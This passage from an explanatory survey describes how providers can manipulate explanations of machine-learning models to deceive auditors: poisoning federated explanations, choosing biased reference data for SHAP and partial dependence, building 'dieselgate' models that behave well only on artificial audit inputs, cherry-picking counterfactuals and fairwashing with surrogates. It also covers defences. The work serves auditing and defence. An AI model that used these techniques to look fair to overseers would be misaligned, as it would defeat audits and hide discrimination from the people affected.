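| 2.0 | right | 6 | 4 |
| 1.9 | left | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The trigger changes the input by only 0.1 but makes the recommended change ten times smaller. Both counterfactuals are true, but the first isn't the smallest change that would work, because the applicant at 2 could also have moved to 1.5, a change of 0.5. An auditor who only checks that the model accepts someone at 6 will find nothing wrong. Starting the search from many nearby points would reveal the difference, at least in a model with few features.

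An attacker can't carry out the attack by Slack and colleagues just by adding false records, because it also requires changing the model's training objective. The most likely attackers are therefore the lender and the company that develops its model. They aren't limited by how much data they control, and they can make accuracy part of the training objective. Artelt and colleagues consider their own attack more realistic because it doesn't require changing the objective.

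### Dishonest participants in federated learning

*Federated learning* gives outsiders a more plausible way to tamper with training data. It lets several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. Each participant, or *client*, trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated weights to a central server, which averages them. The server never receives the training examples, so it can't check them for false ones.

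Clients can also share explanations. In *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026), each client sends the server a summary of the features that matter most for each class. The server combines these summaries into one and sends it back, and the method encourages clients to bring their explanations closer to it. The purpose is to stop the same prediction from having very different explanations at different hospitals.

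A dishonest client can try to distort these explanations while leaving the predictions largely unchanged. It can add training examples that exaggerate the importance of chosen features, or it can falsify the summary it sends, which requires no false training examples.

The defence by Wasif and colleagues relies mainly on the median. Suppose six honest clients rate the importance of a pixel at 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and two dishonest ones rate it at 100. The mean is 27.25, but the median is 3.5. The system also limits the size of each summary, keeps only its largest values and adds a little random noise.

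They tested the defence on images of handwritten digits, with the training data divided among eight clients. Each image has 784 pixels. The table shows how many of the 128 most important pixels changed because of the attack, compared with four other ways of explaining a federated model:

| Share of dishonest clients | Other methods | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 49 | 2 |
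| 30% | 49 | 27 |
| 40% | 49 | 49 |

By this measure, the defence worked well at 20%, partly at 30% and not at all at 40%. At 40% it still did somewhat better than the other methods on another measure, how much the clients' explanations disagree. In the main results for evenly divided data, the average change is 12.2% with the defence and 23.1% with most of the other methods. These figures match the average over all attack strengths, including no attack, so the failure at 40% is not visible in them.

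The defence failed even though most clients were honest. A median can't take an extreme value until at least half of the reports are false, but a pixel can enter or leave the top 128 after a very small change. The server also still takes an ordinary average of the model weights, so the median doesn't protect against a client that manipulates the model itself.

The shares must be approximate, because one client out of eight is already 12.5%, but the experiment suggests that about two dishonest participants could distort the explanations of an undefended system. Such an attack is much more realistic than adding false records to a bank's database, especially if anyone can join the system. In a group of eight hospitals that know each other, two would have to be dishonest or hacked.

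It is less certain whether the model stays accurate. Wasif and colleagues define the attack so that accuracy may fall only by a set amount, but their poisoning results cover the explanations, not accuracy under attack. They also leave to future work the question of attackers who adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew about the median could send values that are only slightly too high, which would be harder to distinguish from honest disagreement.

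The defence may also conflict with the privacy that makes federated learning attractive. The proposed system uses *secure aggregation*, which hides each client's report and, as described, reveals only the average to the server. But the server can't calculate the median of eight reports from their average. It would have to see the individual reports, which may reveal something about each hospital's patients, or use a more complex protocol that computes the median without revealing them.

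## Changing the reference data or the reported outputs

Poisoning the training data has side effects, because a different model also makes different decisions. Someone who changes only the reference data D avoids them:

E(f, x, D, s) → E(f, x, D′, s)

Suppose a second toy lender looks at just two features, annual income in thousands of pounds and years employed:

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × years

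It approves anyone who scores 24 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has worked for three years scores 15 + 6 = 21, so the lender refuses the application. With each SHAP share equal to the weight times the difference from the group's average, two reference groups give very different explanations:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | £40,000 | £25,000 |
| Average years employed | 4 | 6 |
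| Average score | 28 | 24.5 |
| Income's share | −5 | +2.5 |
| Share of years employed | −2 | −6 |
| Total | −7 | −3.5 |

With the first group, income is the main reason for the refusal. With the second, income counts in the applicant's favour and the short employment record is the only problem. An applicant who received the second explanation would have no reason to look for better pay, although another £6,000 a year would have led to approval.

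An auditor could detect the change from the totals, which equal the applicant's score minus the group's average score. If the auditor knew that all applicants average 28, they would expect −7 and notice the −3.5. But the lender can avoid detection by choosing people who average £30,000 and six and a half years. Their average score is 15 + 13 = 28, so the total is −7 again, but income's share is now 0 and the employment record accounts for the whole difference.

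### Bending a partial dependence curve

Partial dependence curves also average over reference rows. For this lender, changing the rows can only move the income curve up or down, because each extra £1,000 of income adds half a point to everyone's score. A curve's shape can change only if the feature's effect depends on other features.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, give an extreme example. Their model outputs 1 if two numbers, x₁ and x₂, have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The curve for x₁ then depends entirely on how often x₂ is positive in the reference data:

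| Rows with a positive x₂ | Curve where x₁ is negative | Curve where x₁ is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The same model can therefore have a curve that rises, stays flat or falls.

In their 2021 paper on fooling partial dependence, Baniecki and colleagues searched for reference data that would have this kind of effect on realistic models. They used two search methods:

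- A *genetic algorithm* keeps a collection of altered datasets, swaps columns between them, adds random noise and keeps the versions that come closest to the goal. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.
- A *gradient method* calculates how each number in the dataset affects the curve and adjusts the numbers accordingly. It is more efficient, but it needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, such as a neural network.

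They ran two kinds of attack. The goal of a targeted attack is to bring the curve as close as possible to one that the attacker chose in advance. The goal of an untargeted attack, which they call a robustness check, is to move the curve as far as possible from the original. Neither kind changes the column that the curve describes.

One of their two datasets was artificial. The statistician Jerome Friedman's formula generated its outcomes:

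y = 10 sin(π x₁x₂) + 20 (x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

They attacked the curve for x₁, whose effect depends on x₂. In the other dataset, which contains 13 facts about each heart patient, they attacked the curve for age. They altered only columns with continuous values, such as blood pressure.

The targeted runs changed the direction of the curves on both datasets. For one heart model, a support vector machine, altering just two other columns could make the prediction appear to rise or fall with age. In another example, a developer wants to hide from an auditor that the model uses the patient's sex. With one altered dataset, the partial dependence for sex stayed at about 0.5, as if sex made no difference. With another, it reached about 0.7, which someone could use to make the model look unfair.

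Baniecki and colleagues suggest that someone looking at the data might not notice such changes. In the age example, the average distance between the original and altered columns was only 0.021 or 0.027, where 0 means identical distributions. But if that average includes the 11 columns they didn't change, the two altered columns averaged about 0.14 to 0.18, which would be easier to spot.

### Why complex models are easier to manipulate

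In the untargeted runs, the more flexible models were usually easier to manipulate. The table gives the genetic algorithm's results for the heart data. Baniecki and colleagues report the average squared distance between the two curves, multiplied by a million, so dividing by a million and taking the square root gives the typical shift in the predicted probability.

| Model | Reported distance | Typical shift, in percentage points |
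|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 20 | 0.4 |
| Gradient boosting | 77 | 0.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 133 | 1.2 |
| Support vector machine | 451 | 2.1 |
| Neural network | 501 | 2.2 |
| Single decision tree | 798 | 2.8 |

The ranking fits the idea that the attack depends on features that affect each other. The shifts are small, so this search would rarely have misled anyone about the effect of age, but the example with the patient's sex is more worrying.

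Adding trees made the gradient boosting model easier to manipulate but the random forest harder. For gradient boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, the distance rose from 1 with 10 trees to 321 with 320 trees. For the random forest, which averages its trees' predictions, it fell from 62 to 13.

Irrelevant columns usually helped the attacker. When Baniecki and colleagues added eight columns of random numbers to the heart data before training, the distance for a neural network with three layers of 32 neurons rose from 41 to 227. One of the exceptions was a network with one wide layer, whose distance on the artificial data fell from 54 to 39.

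The 2024 paper by Baniecki and colleagues proves a limit on how far such an attack can go. If the model's predictions always lie between −B and B, then at every point

change in the curve ≤ 2B × d

where d is the *total variation distance*, the share of the data distribution that one would have to replace to turn the old one into the new one. When predictions are probabilities, the limit is even tighter. Replacing 10% of the rows changes 10% of the numbers in the average, each by at most 1, so the curve can't move by more than 0.1.

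This limit depends on how many rows differ, not by how much. The 2021 attacks can change every row slightly, so that no altered row matches an original one. In that case, d is 1 and the limit rules out nothing.

### What the attack assumes

The 2021 attack assumes that the attacker can alter the dataset freely and that the auditor has no access to the original. Baniecki and colleagues list the second assumption as a limitation. That assumption could hold when a hospital sends a file to an outside reviewer, but the attacker would risk being caught if the reviewer could compare even a few rows with the patients' records, because some of the values are invented.

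The paper's title calls the attack "data poisoning", and some later papers wrongly describe it as an attack on training data, although the altered data affect only the explanation.

### Selecting the reference rows for SHAP

The same idea works on SHAP. In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) used an algorithm that works for any model to alter tabular data and change SHAP explanations in healthcare and finance. According to a project description from NCN, Poland's national funding agency for basic research, the researchers manipulated both individual SHAP attributions and SHAP's overall ranking of features.

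A dishonest company doesn't even have to invent data. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed that it can be enough to choose which real rows to send. They imagine an audit for discrimination:

1. The auditor obtains the model's scores for all women and all men in the company's data, and finds that women score lower on average.
2. The company replies that its model doesn't rely on gender, and that the gap comes from acceptable factors. For a job that involves heavy lifting, this might be physical strength.
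3. To test this claim, the auditor asks for data to run SHAP. For privacy reasons, the company sends only a sample of women and a sample of men, but it lets the auditor run the model on any input.
4. The auditor compares every woman in the sample with every man and averages the shares. These add up to the difference between the two groups' average scores. A large negative share for gender suggests that the model uses gender directly.

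Sending a sample wouldn't look suspicious, because the standard SHAP software uses only 100 randomly chosen reference rows when a dataset is larger than that.

In the attack, the company picks the women at random but selects the men. It looks for a selection that minimises

size of gender's share + λ × distance between the scores of the selected men and those of all men

A larger λ makes the selection harder to detect but reduces its effect. Everything the company sends is genuine, and the auditor can reproduce the misleading explanation with ordinary software.

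It may seem strange that the choice of men could affect gender's share, since all of them are men. If the model simply added a fixed number of points for being male, it couldn't. The attack needs a model in which the effect of gender depends on something else. Suppose a lender gives everyone 20 points but takes 10 points away from women who have been in their job for less than three years. A woman who has been in hers for one year scores 10, and her shares depend on which man the auditor compares her with:

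| The man's time in his job | The man's score | Gender's share | Job tenure's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| Five years | 20 | −5 | −5 |

In the first comparison, gender is the only difference. In the second, the woman would have scored 20 if either her gender or her job tenure had been different, so SHAP divides the 10 points equally between the two. The lender can therefore halve gender's share by sending only men with long tenure instead of only men with short tenure. Every man scores 20, so no one can detect the selection from the scores.

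### How well did the statistical checks work?

Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 attacks, each with samples of 200 people or communities from each group. They tried several types of model on four datasets:

| Data | Sensitive feature | Median reduction in its share |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 6,150 offenders in Florida | Race | about 90% |
| Marketing: 41,175 customers of a Portuguese bank | Age | about 90% |
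| Adult Income: 48,842 people in the 1994 US census | Gender | about 50% |
| Communities and Crime: 1,994 US communities | Percentage of white residents | about 50% |

In one example with the census data, gender went from the most negative share to the sixth most negative. The difference between men's and women's average scores remains, and the shares must still add up to it, so the explanation attributes more of it to other features.

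The auditor in these experiments used two statistical tests to compare scores in the company's sample with those of the whole group. One test compared the full range of scores, and the other compared the averages. The tests were properly calibrated, wrongly flagging only 3.8% to 5% of honest samples, but they consistently failed to detect the attacks.

This is less surprising given that the company in the experiments knows the auditor's tests, runs them on its own selections, and rejects any method of selection that they would detect too often (more than 10% of the time, in one example). The experiments show that these two tests are inadequate, but a different test might work. Both used only the model's scores, because the auditor didn't have the other features for the whole dataset. In the example with the 20 points, an auditor who knew how long men in general had been in their jobs would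 soon notice that the sample was unusual. Auditors could also prevent the attack by drawing the sample themselves.

The same tests were much better at catching a genetic algorithm based on earlier work by Baniecki and colleagues. They soon detected it on the marketing and crime data. They caught it less often on the census data, but there the algorithm reduced gender's share by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours. Laberge and colleagues give two reasons. The genetic algorithm doesn't try to keep the new data similar to the old, and it can create people with unrealistic combinations of features, for whom the model's scores are unpredictable.

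The selection attack also has limits. It works only on the marginal version of SHAP, although most methods in the standard software use that version. It was also designed to hide one feature at a time. In the census data, relationship and marital status also reveal a person's gender. When Laberge and colleagues tried to hide all three features, they reduced two of the shares considerably, but the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative.

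A company can also change how it encodes the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) considers a vendor that wants to use a protected feature without SHAP ranking it highly in an audit. The vendor can group ages into ranges or combine racial categories until the feature's rank falls. Developers often group data in these ways for good reasons, so the auditor may not suspect anything.

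### A model that behaves well when someone tests it

Like partial dependence, SHAP can create unrealistic cases, such as a 21-year-old with 30 years of employment, and so can LIME when it alters copies of a real case. A dishonest provider can exploit this by building a model that treats these artificial cases differently from real ones. Unlike the attacks on the reference data, this attack requires changing the model.

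Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, introduced this attack and published it at a conference in 2020. Their dishonest model has three parts: a biased model, a harmless one, and a detector that decides which of the two to use:

- if the case looks real, the biased model decides
- if the case looks artificial, the harmless model decides.

Real applicants get biased decisions, but the explanation mostly describes the harmless model. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

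Slack and colleagues used an extreme version of the biased model, which made decisions based only on race or gender. The harmless model usually relied on one or two columns of random numbers, but for the German credit data it used loan payments relative to income. The table shows how often the attack removed the protected feature from first place in the explanation.

| Data | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
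|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

The attack worked less well on SHAP, partly because the shares it assigns to features must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If no single harmless feature can account for this difference, SHAP spreads it over several features, and the protected feature may still rank first.

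The attack on SHAP also had a drawback for the attacker, because it hid the discrimination partly by reducing it. The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions about real cases as the biased model, but those built to fool SHAP agreed with it on only 91% of the COMPAS cases, 80% of the credit cases and 75% of the communities. A harmless model that uses random numbers agrees with the biased one about half the time by chance, so it must have decided roughly half of the communities to produce different decisions in 25% of them.

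The provider also has to anticipate which explanation method the auditor will use. Models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed results against LIME. But the attacks still worked when the auditor changed some settings, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of reference points in SHAP.

### Defences against dishonest models

One way to defeat this attack is to make the artificial cases more realistic, so that the detector can't recognise them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a large house. When SHAP hides its price, it may substitute the price of a small house, and the result is easy to identify as artificial. They replaced this step with generators that learn which values occur together. To make the test harder, they also let the attacker train the detector with the same generators.

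The best generator, which uses a random forest, made LIME much more resistant on the COMPAS and German credit data but not on the crime data. Many columns in the crime data are percentages that must add up to 100, and the generator probably didn't learn this. The improved SHAP was less resistant than the improved LIME, and another generator made LIME easier to fool than before. The defence therefore depends on finding a suitable generator for each dataset. IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values, was quite resistant without any changes.

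The generators also need data to learn from, so Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. They point out that the defence doesn't have to work every time, because a few explanations that reveal the bias would alert a regulator.

Another option is the conditional version of SHAP, but correlations can mislead it. In an experiment from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), when nobody had tampered with the model, the marginal version correctly ranked one of two features first in every case. The conditional version ranked the other feature first in about a quarter of cases. The paper proposes a different way to restrict the calculation to realistic data. When the researchers changed how the model behaved away from real data, this method gave the second feature less importance than any alternative did.

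Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, instead try to catch the dishonest model. Their method takes real cases that the auditor has collected and records the model's decisions about them. When the explanation method creates an artificial case, the auditor checks whether the decision fits those for similar real cases:

normality = distance to cases with the other decision / (that distance + distance to cases with the same decision)

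Suppose the model approves an artificial applicant, but the nearby real applicants it approved are at a distance of 3 and those it refused are at 1. The normality is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, which is suspiciously low. A model built to deceive auditors produces many such results because its harmless part contradicts its biased decisions about real people. The auditor can calculate normality without knowing which decisions were right.

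To decide whether the whole model is dishonest, the auditor compares the results for artificial and real cases. This gives a score that should be higher if the model treats them differently. Carmichael and Scheirer tested their method on the same three datasets, with three honest models and five dishonest ones:

| Explanation method | Scores of honest models | Scores of dishonest models |
|---|---|---|
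| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.12 would have separated the two groups for SHAP, but for LIME it had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. Nobody could be confident of choosing a threshold in that narrow range before seeing the results, so the evidence for the detector is much stronger for SHAP.

The method can also repair an explanation by discarding suspicious artificial cases and generating new ones. On one measure of whether LIME identified the features that the model used, an honest COMPAS model scored 0.31 and a dishonest one 0.10. The repair raised the dishonest model's score to 0.31. The auditor needs real cases, but the method worked almost as well with 10% of the available COMPAS data. A greater weakness is that Carmichael and Scheirer tested it against the original attack, not one designed to evade it. *SHLIME*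 (2025), a more recent proposed defence, starts from the same attack.

None of these methods would reliably catch a company that selects its reference rows. Its model can treat artificial and real cases the same way, and all the rows it sends are real.

### Tampering with reported scores

SHAP explanations can also mislead an auditor if someone changes the model's scores before the auditor receives them. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) found that this tampering can hide a protected feature's influence. The model itself can stay the same, so inspecting it would not reveal the change. The auditor would have to run the model independently on some of the same cases and compare the results with the reported scores.

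## Choosing a convenient explanation, and whether an auditor can tell

A provider can mislead people without changing the model, the application, the reference data or the scores. The applicant refused by the first toy lender had three true counterfactuals, about income, debt and time in the job, and the lender can send whichever it likes. In the earlier notation, this changes only the settings s, if they include the rule for choosing among results.

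How much room this gives a provider depends on how many defensible explanations there are, and on whether an outsider can reconstruct the choice.

### How often do methods disagree?

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

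Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. For two explanations that each list their k most important features,

feature agreement = number of features on both lists / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position on both lists, and sign agreement only if it has the same sign. For the toy lender's refused applicant, SHAP gave −10 for income, −6 for years in the job and −4 for debt. LIME gave 3 for years, −2 for debt and 1 for income. With k = 2, the results are

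| Measure | Agreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | ½ | only years in the job is on both lists |
| Rank | 0 | it comes second in SHAP and first in LIME |
| Sign | 0 | it is −6 in SHAP and +3 in LIME |

The signs differ because this applicant's short job record lowered the score, while a longer one would raise it.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets to see how common such disagreement is. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some people. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the regions being ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked large patches in very similar orders, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that ranked single pixels had a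 correlation of only 0.001.

They also asked 25 people from universities and companies to choose between conflicting explanations. When a disagreement involved SHAP, participants usually chose SHAP's explanation, and many gave reasons that had nothing to do with the case, such as the theory behind a method or how new it was. Others chose the explanation that matched their intuition, which is risky when the goal is to find out whether the model does something unexpected.

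Fourteen of the participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring something like faithfulness. The paper reports the first two groups together as 86%, but that is only 12 of 14 people. None of them was trying to deceive anyone, but if honest analysts choose explanations by habit, a dishonest one can pick whichever is most convenient without breaking any rule.

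Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is honest either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much the methods disagree about a model. This could make explanations less confusing, but a provider could also use it to make a misleading explanation look well supported.

### Strategies and motives

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways to get a convenient explanation without changing the model or the data. The provider can switch to another method, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it produces an explanation that suits them. Switching methods between applicants is the easiest to notice, because a list of each input's share in the decision looks nothing like a counterfactual.

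Switching between counterfactual methods is less conspicuous, and it can change the explanation completely. Goethals and colleagues show the results of ten methods for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One method found no counterfactual. Another changed only the applicant's other investments, a third changed only the bank account, and a fourth changed all 14 features. A provider could include any feature in the explanation by choosing a method that changes it.

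Some software makes it even easier to keep a feature out of an explanation. DiCE, one of the methods in the poisoning experiments, lets its user list the features that may change. If gender isn't on the list, no counterfactual will show that the decision depended on gender. The provider could plausibly justify leaving it out on the grounds that people don't want advice to change their gender.

Hiding discrimination is only one possible motive. In other scenarios from Goethals and colleagues, a recruitment company tells a candidate that knowing the programming language Python would have secured an interview, and advertises a Python course next to the explanation. A lender picks the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable interest rate. A campaigner for stricter immigration rules has a model that predicts how well immigrants integrate, and publicises the importance of language skills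 but not of government support.

The most troubling scenario can occur even when the model doesn't discriminate. An employer could give short, practical advice to the applicants it prefers and tell older applicants to change things they can't change. The same decision rule would apply to both groups, but only the preferred applicants would learn how to satisfy it.

### A definition of cherry-picking

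To call a choice dishonest, one needs to know what the provider should have chosen. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, start from the *explanation specification*, the full recipe for producing and selecting an explanation. It includes the models, the methods with their settings and random seeds, and a criterion u that scores each candidate. Running every permitted method on every permitted model gives a set of candidates for the person x. A candidate e is *cherry-picked* if it is not top-ranked, which means that the set contains some other candidate e′ with

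u(x, e′) > u(x, e)

or with an equal score and a better place under the rule for breaking ties.

Their example is a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job and has been refused a loan. Five changes would get her approved:

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
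| e3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

Suppose the lender's criterion is to change as few features as possible. Then e1 wins, and the lender would have to tell her that she would have been approved as a man with €3,000 more. If it sends e3 instead, which leaves her gender alone, it is cherry-picking. (The paper's text names e4 as the lender's evasive choice, but e4 changes gender too.)

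The lender can cover its tracks by announcing a different criterion, the smallest distance. To calculate the distance, Hinns and colleagues rescale income and age so that the lowest value among the applicant and the five candidates is 0 and the highest is 1. A change of gender or type of job counts as 1. This gives

- e1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044
- e3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Now e3 ranks first, and the lender can truthfully report that it sent the closest counterfactual. Distance is a normal criterion, but choosing it after seeing the candidates is dishonest. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*, because the lender omits the real criterion from its account.

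The margin is also very small. If the lender had measured income over a range of €20,000 instead of €10,000, the distances would be 1.011 for e1 and 1.021 for e3, and e1 would be chosen again. A provider that can't change the criterion may therefore get the same result by changing the scale.

One weakness of the definition is that it depends on the provider's true criterion. A lender that had always avoided mentioning gender as a matter of policy would send e3, which ranks first under that policy. Hinns and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the specification is sound and fixed independently of the results, but they leave each field to decide what makes it sound. That decision matters because leaving gender out is sensible in advice to an applicant but unacceptable in an audit for discrimination.

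### What an auditor can find out

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice if a provider kept sex, relationship and marital status out of its explanations. They used census data, a random forest and a version of DiCE that searches at random. This version replaces one feature with a value from another person's record, then two features, and so on until the prediction changes.

With *full access*, the auditor receives the code, the model, the seeds and the stated criterion. In these examples, the provider ran DiCE with ten seeds, which gave ten candidates for each person. When the provider claimed to have chosen the closest candidate, the auditor could rerun the search and see that the provider often hadn't. When the provider claimed to have chosen the candidate with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first 10 cases, but in 8 of the first 100, another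 candidate needed fewer changes.

The number of changes is a whole number, so candidates often tie, and a provider can choose the convenient one without getting a worse score. A tie-breaking rule would remove some of this freedom if the auditor also checked that the provider followed it. A larger sample also helps. If 8% of cases reveal the deception, an auditor who checks 10 random cases has a 43% chance of finding none of them (0.92¹⁰), but an auditor who checks 50 has a chance of under 2%. Full access therefore gives an auditor a good chance of catching a provider that misstates its criterion, unless the stated criterion fits every case.

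With *partial access*, the auditor lacks something needed to reproduce the candidates, such as the random seeds, and might instead look for signs of poor quality, such as a high number of changes. But a search that can't change three features doesn't always need more changes than an unrestricted one. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people, and the restricted search needed fewer changes in 25 pairs. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so a narrower search can happen to find a simple answer sooner.

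The paper concludes that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. This seems slightly too strong, because the restricted search would have won about half the pairs if the restriction made no difference. The averages contain some information, but too little to help an auditor who sees a single run.

An auditor could also check which features the explanations never change. This is simpler than the quality measures Hinns and colleagues used, which were the number of changes, the distance and the plausibility of the result. If none of 500 explanations changes sex or marital status, but an ordinary search on a similar model often does, the omission is suspicious. The provider might reply that it left out features people can't change, but it would then have to admit the restriction.

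With *explanation-only access*, the auditor has only the explanations, perhaps pooled by a group of applicants. For this level, Hinns and colleagues offer proofs instead of experiments. If the provider could have used any model, method and criterion, any explanation might have been the top-ranked one, and nobody can show that it wasn't.

The exception is a provider that claims to use a simple kind of model. Suppose a lender says its model is linear. It tells a woman who earns 40,000 that she needs to earn more than 50,000 to be approved, and tells a man who earns 60,000 that he would have been approved if he earned less than 50,000. In a linear model, more income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so the lender must have used a different kind of model to produce both explanations.

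Pooling has limited power even if the applicants can also ask for new decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that checking such explanations against each other can take an impractically large number of queries when there are many features. This is because an explanation that holds only for people very similar to one applicant can be compared only with those people's results. Even if a lender recorded 20 features only as high or low, there would be over a million possible applicants, and most would have nobody very similar in the pool.

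### Why reproducing an explanation is not enough

If an auditor with full access reruns the stated procedure and gets exactly the explanation that the applicant received, the match proves that the procedure can produce that explanation, but it doesn't show how the provider chose the procedure.

For example, a lender might use a random search that leaves gender out of the explanation one time in ten. If the lender tries 50 seeds, it has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one such explanation. Suppose seed 37 produces one, and the lender reports only that seed. The auditor runs seed 37, gets the same result and finds nothing wrong, because the files don't record the other 49 runs. They also don't record the criteria, settings and methods that the lender tried and abandoned. Hinns and colleagues write that verification can confirm that a provider followed the declared specification, but not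 that it disclosed everything it tried.

Cryptography can close part of this gap. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a lender first publish a *commitment*, a code that reveals nothing about the model's weights but prevents the lender from later substituting different ones. The lender can commit to the explanation method's settings in the same way. With each explanation, the lender then sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the applicant verify, without learning the weights, that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model.

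The system also prevents the lender from choosing the seed. The lender commits to one random number, the applicant supplies another, and the sum of the two numbers determines LIME's random samples, so neither side can control the result alone. In tests with very small neural networks, the lender needed up to a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant needed about a tenth of a second to check it.

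This stops a lender from switching models between the decision and the explanation, or rerunning LIME for each applicant. But the lender could still try many settings and commit to the most convenient ones. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent a lender from training a model to make biased decisions with harmless-looking explanations. The proof would then confirm that the lender had computed a misleading explanation correctly.

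### Detecting a simple model that looks too fair

A provider can also choose a convenient explanation for a whole model. A common approach is to train a *surrogate*, a simple model such as a small decision tree that imitates the complex one. Many surrogates imitate it about equally well, but some look fairer than others. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced an algorithm that lists simple sets of rules, taking into account both their fairness and how closely they imitate the original model.

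An auditor might suspect any surrogate that looks fairer than the model. However, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved in 2022 that this can happen without any dishonesty. They measure unfairness by the gap between two groups' approval rates. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F the share of its refusals that the surrogate wrongly approves. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

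surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F)

Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the surrogate has T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. The surrogate approves 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of men and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of women. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 only because the surrogate is imperfect.

To make the gap disappear, a dishonest provider needs a surrogate that makes different mistakes for men and women. If the surrogate still approves 58% of men, it could reach 58% for women by approving 95% of the women the model approves and wrongly approving a third of the women the model refuses, compared with only a tenth of the refused men. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector that compares the surrogate's error rates for the two groups and raises an alarm if a measure of the difference exceeds a threshold.

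They also tested it against a provider that knows about the detector and tries to stay below the threshold. For one model of the COMPAS data, the true gap was 21.4 percentage points:

| Alarm threshold | Smallest gap a surrogate could show without detection |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 10.7 points |

At the higher threshold the provider could hide all the unfairness, and at the lower one it could still hide half. An even lower threshold would let the provider hide less, but the auditor would wrongly accuse honest providers more often, because their surrogates aren't exactly equally accurate for both groups either.

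Collecting new cases may not expose the deception. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that a misleading surrogate can also justify later decisions about people outside the group it was built for, and even decisions made by other models.

The detector works only for surrogates and only for this measure of fairness. It also requires the real decisions about a set of people and each person's group. An auditor who has this data can calculate the model's gap for these people without looking at the surrogate. The detector is useful for showing that the provider's explanation is dishonest, but the auditor doesn't need it to find out whether the decisions are unequal.

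### Do post-hoc explanations fail when interests conflict?

Bordt and colleagues generalise this point. They argue that post-hoc explanations are useless or harmful in adversarial settings, for three reasons:

1. The provider can choose among many plausible explanations.
2. No explanation is uniquely correct, so an examiner can't show that the provider chose wrongly.
3. An examiner who can query the model should test it directly and ignore the explanations.

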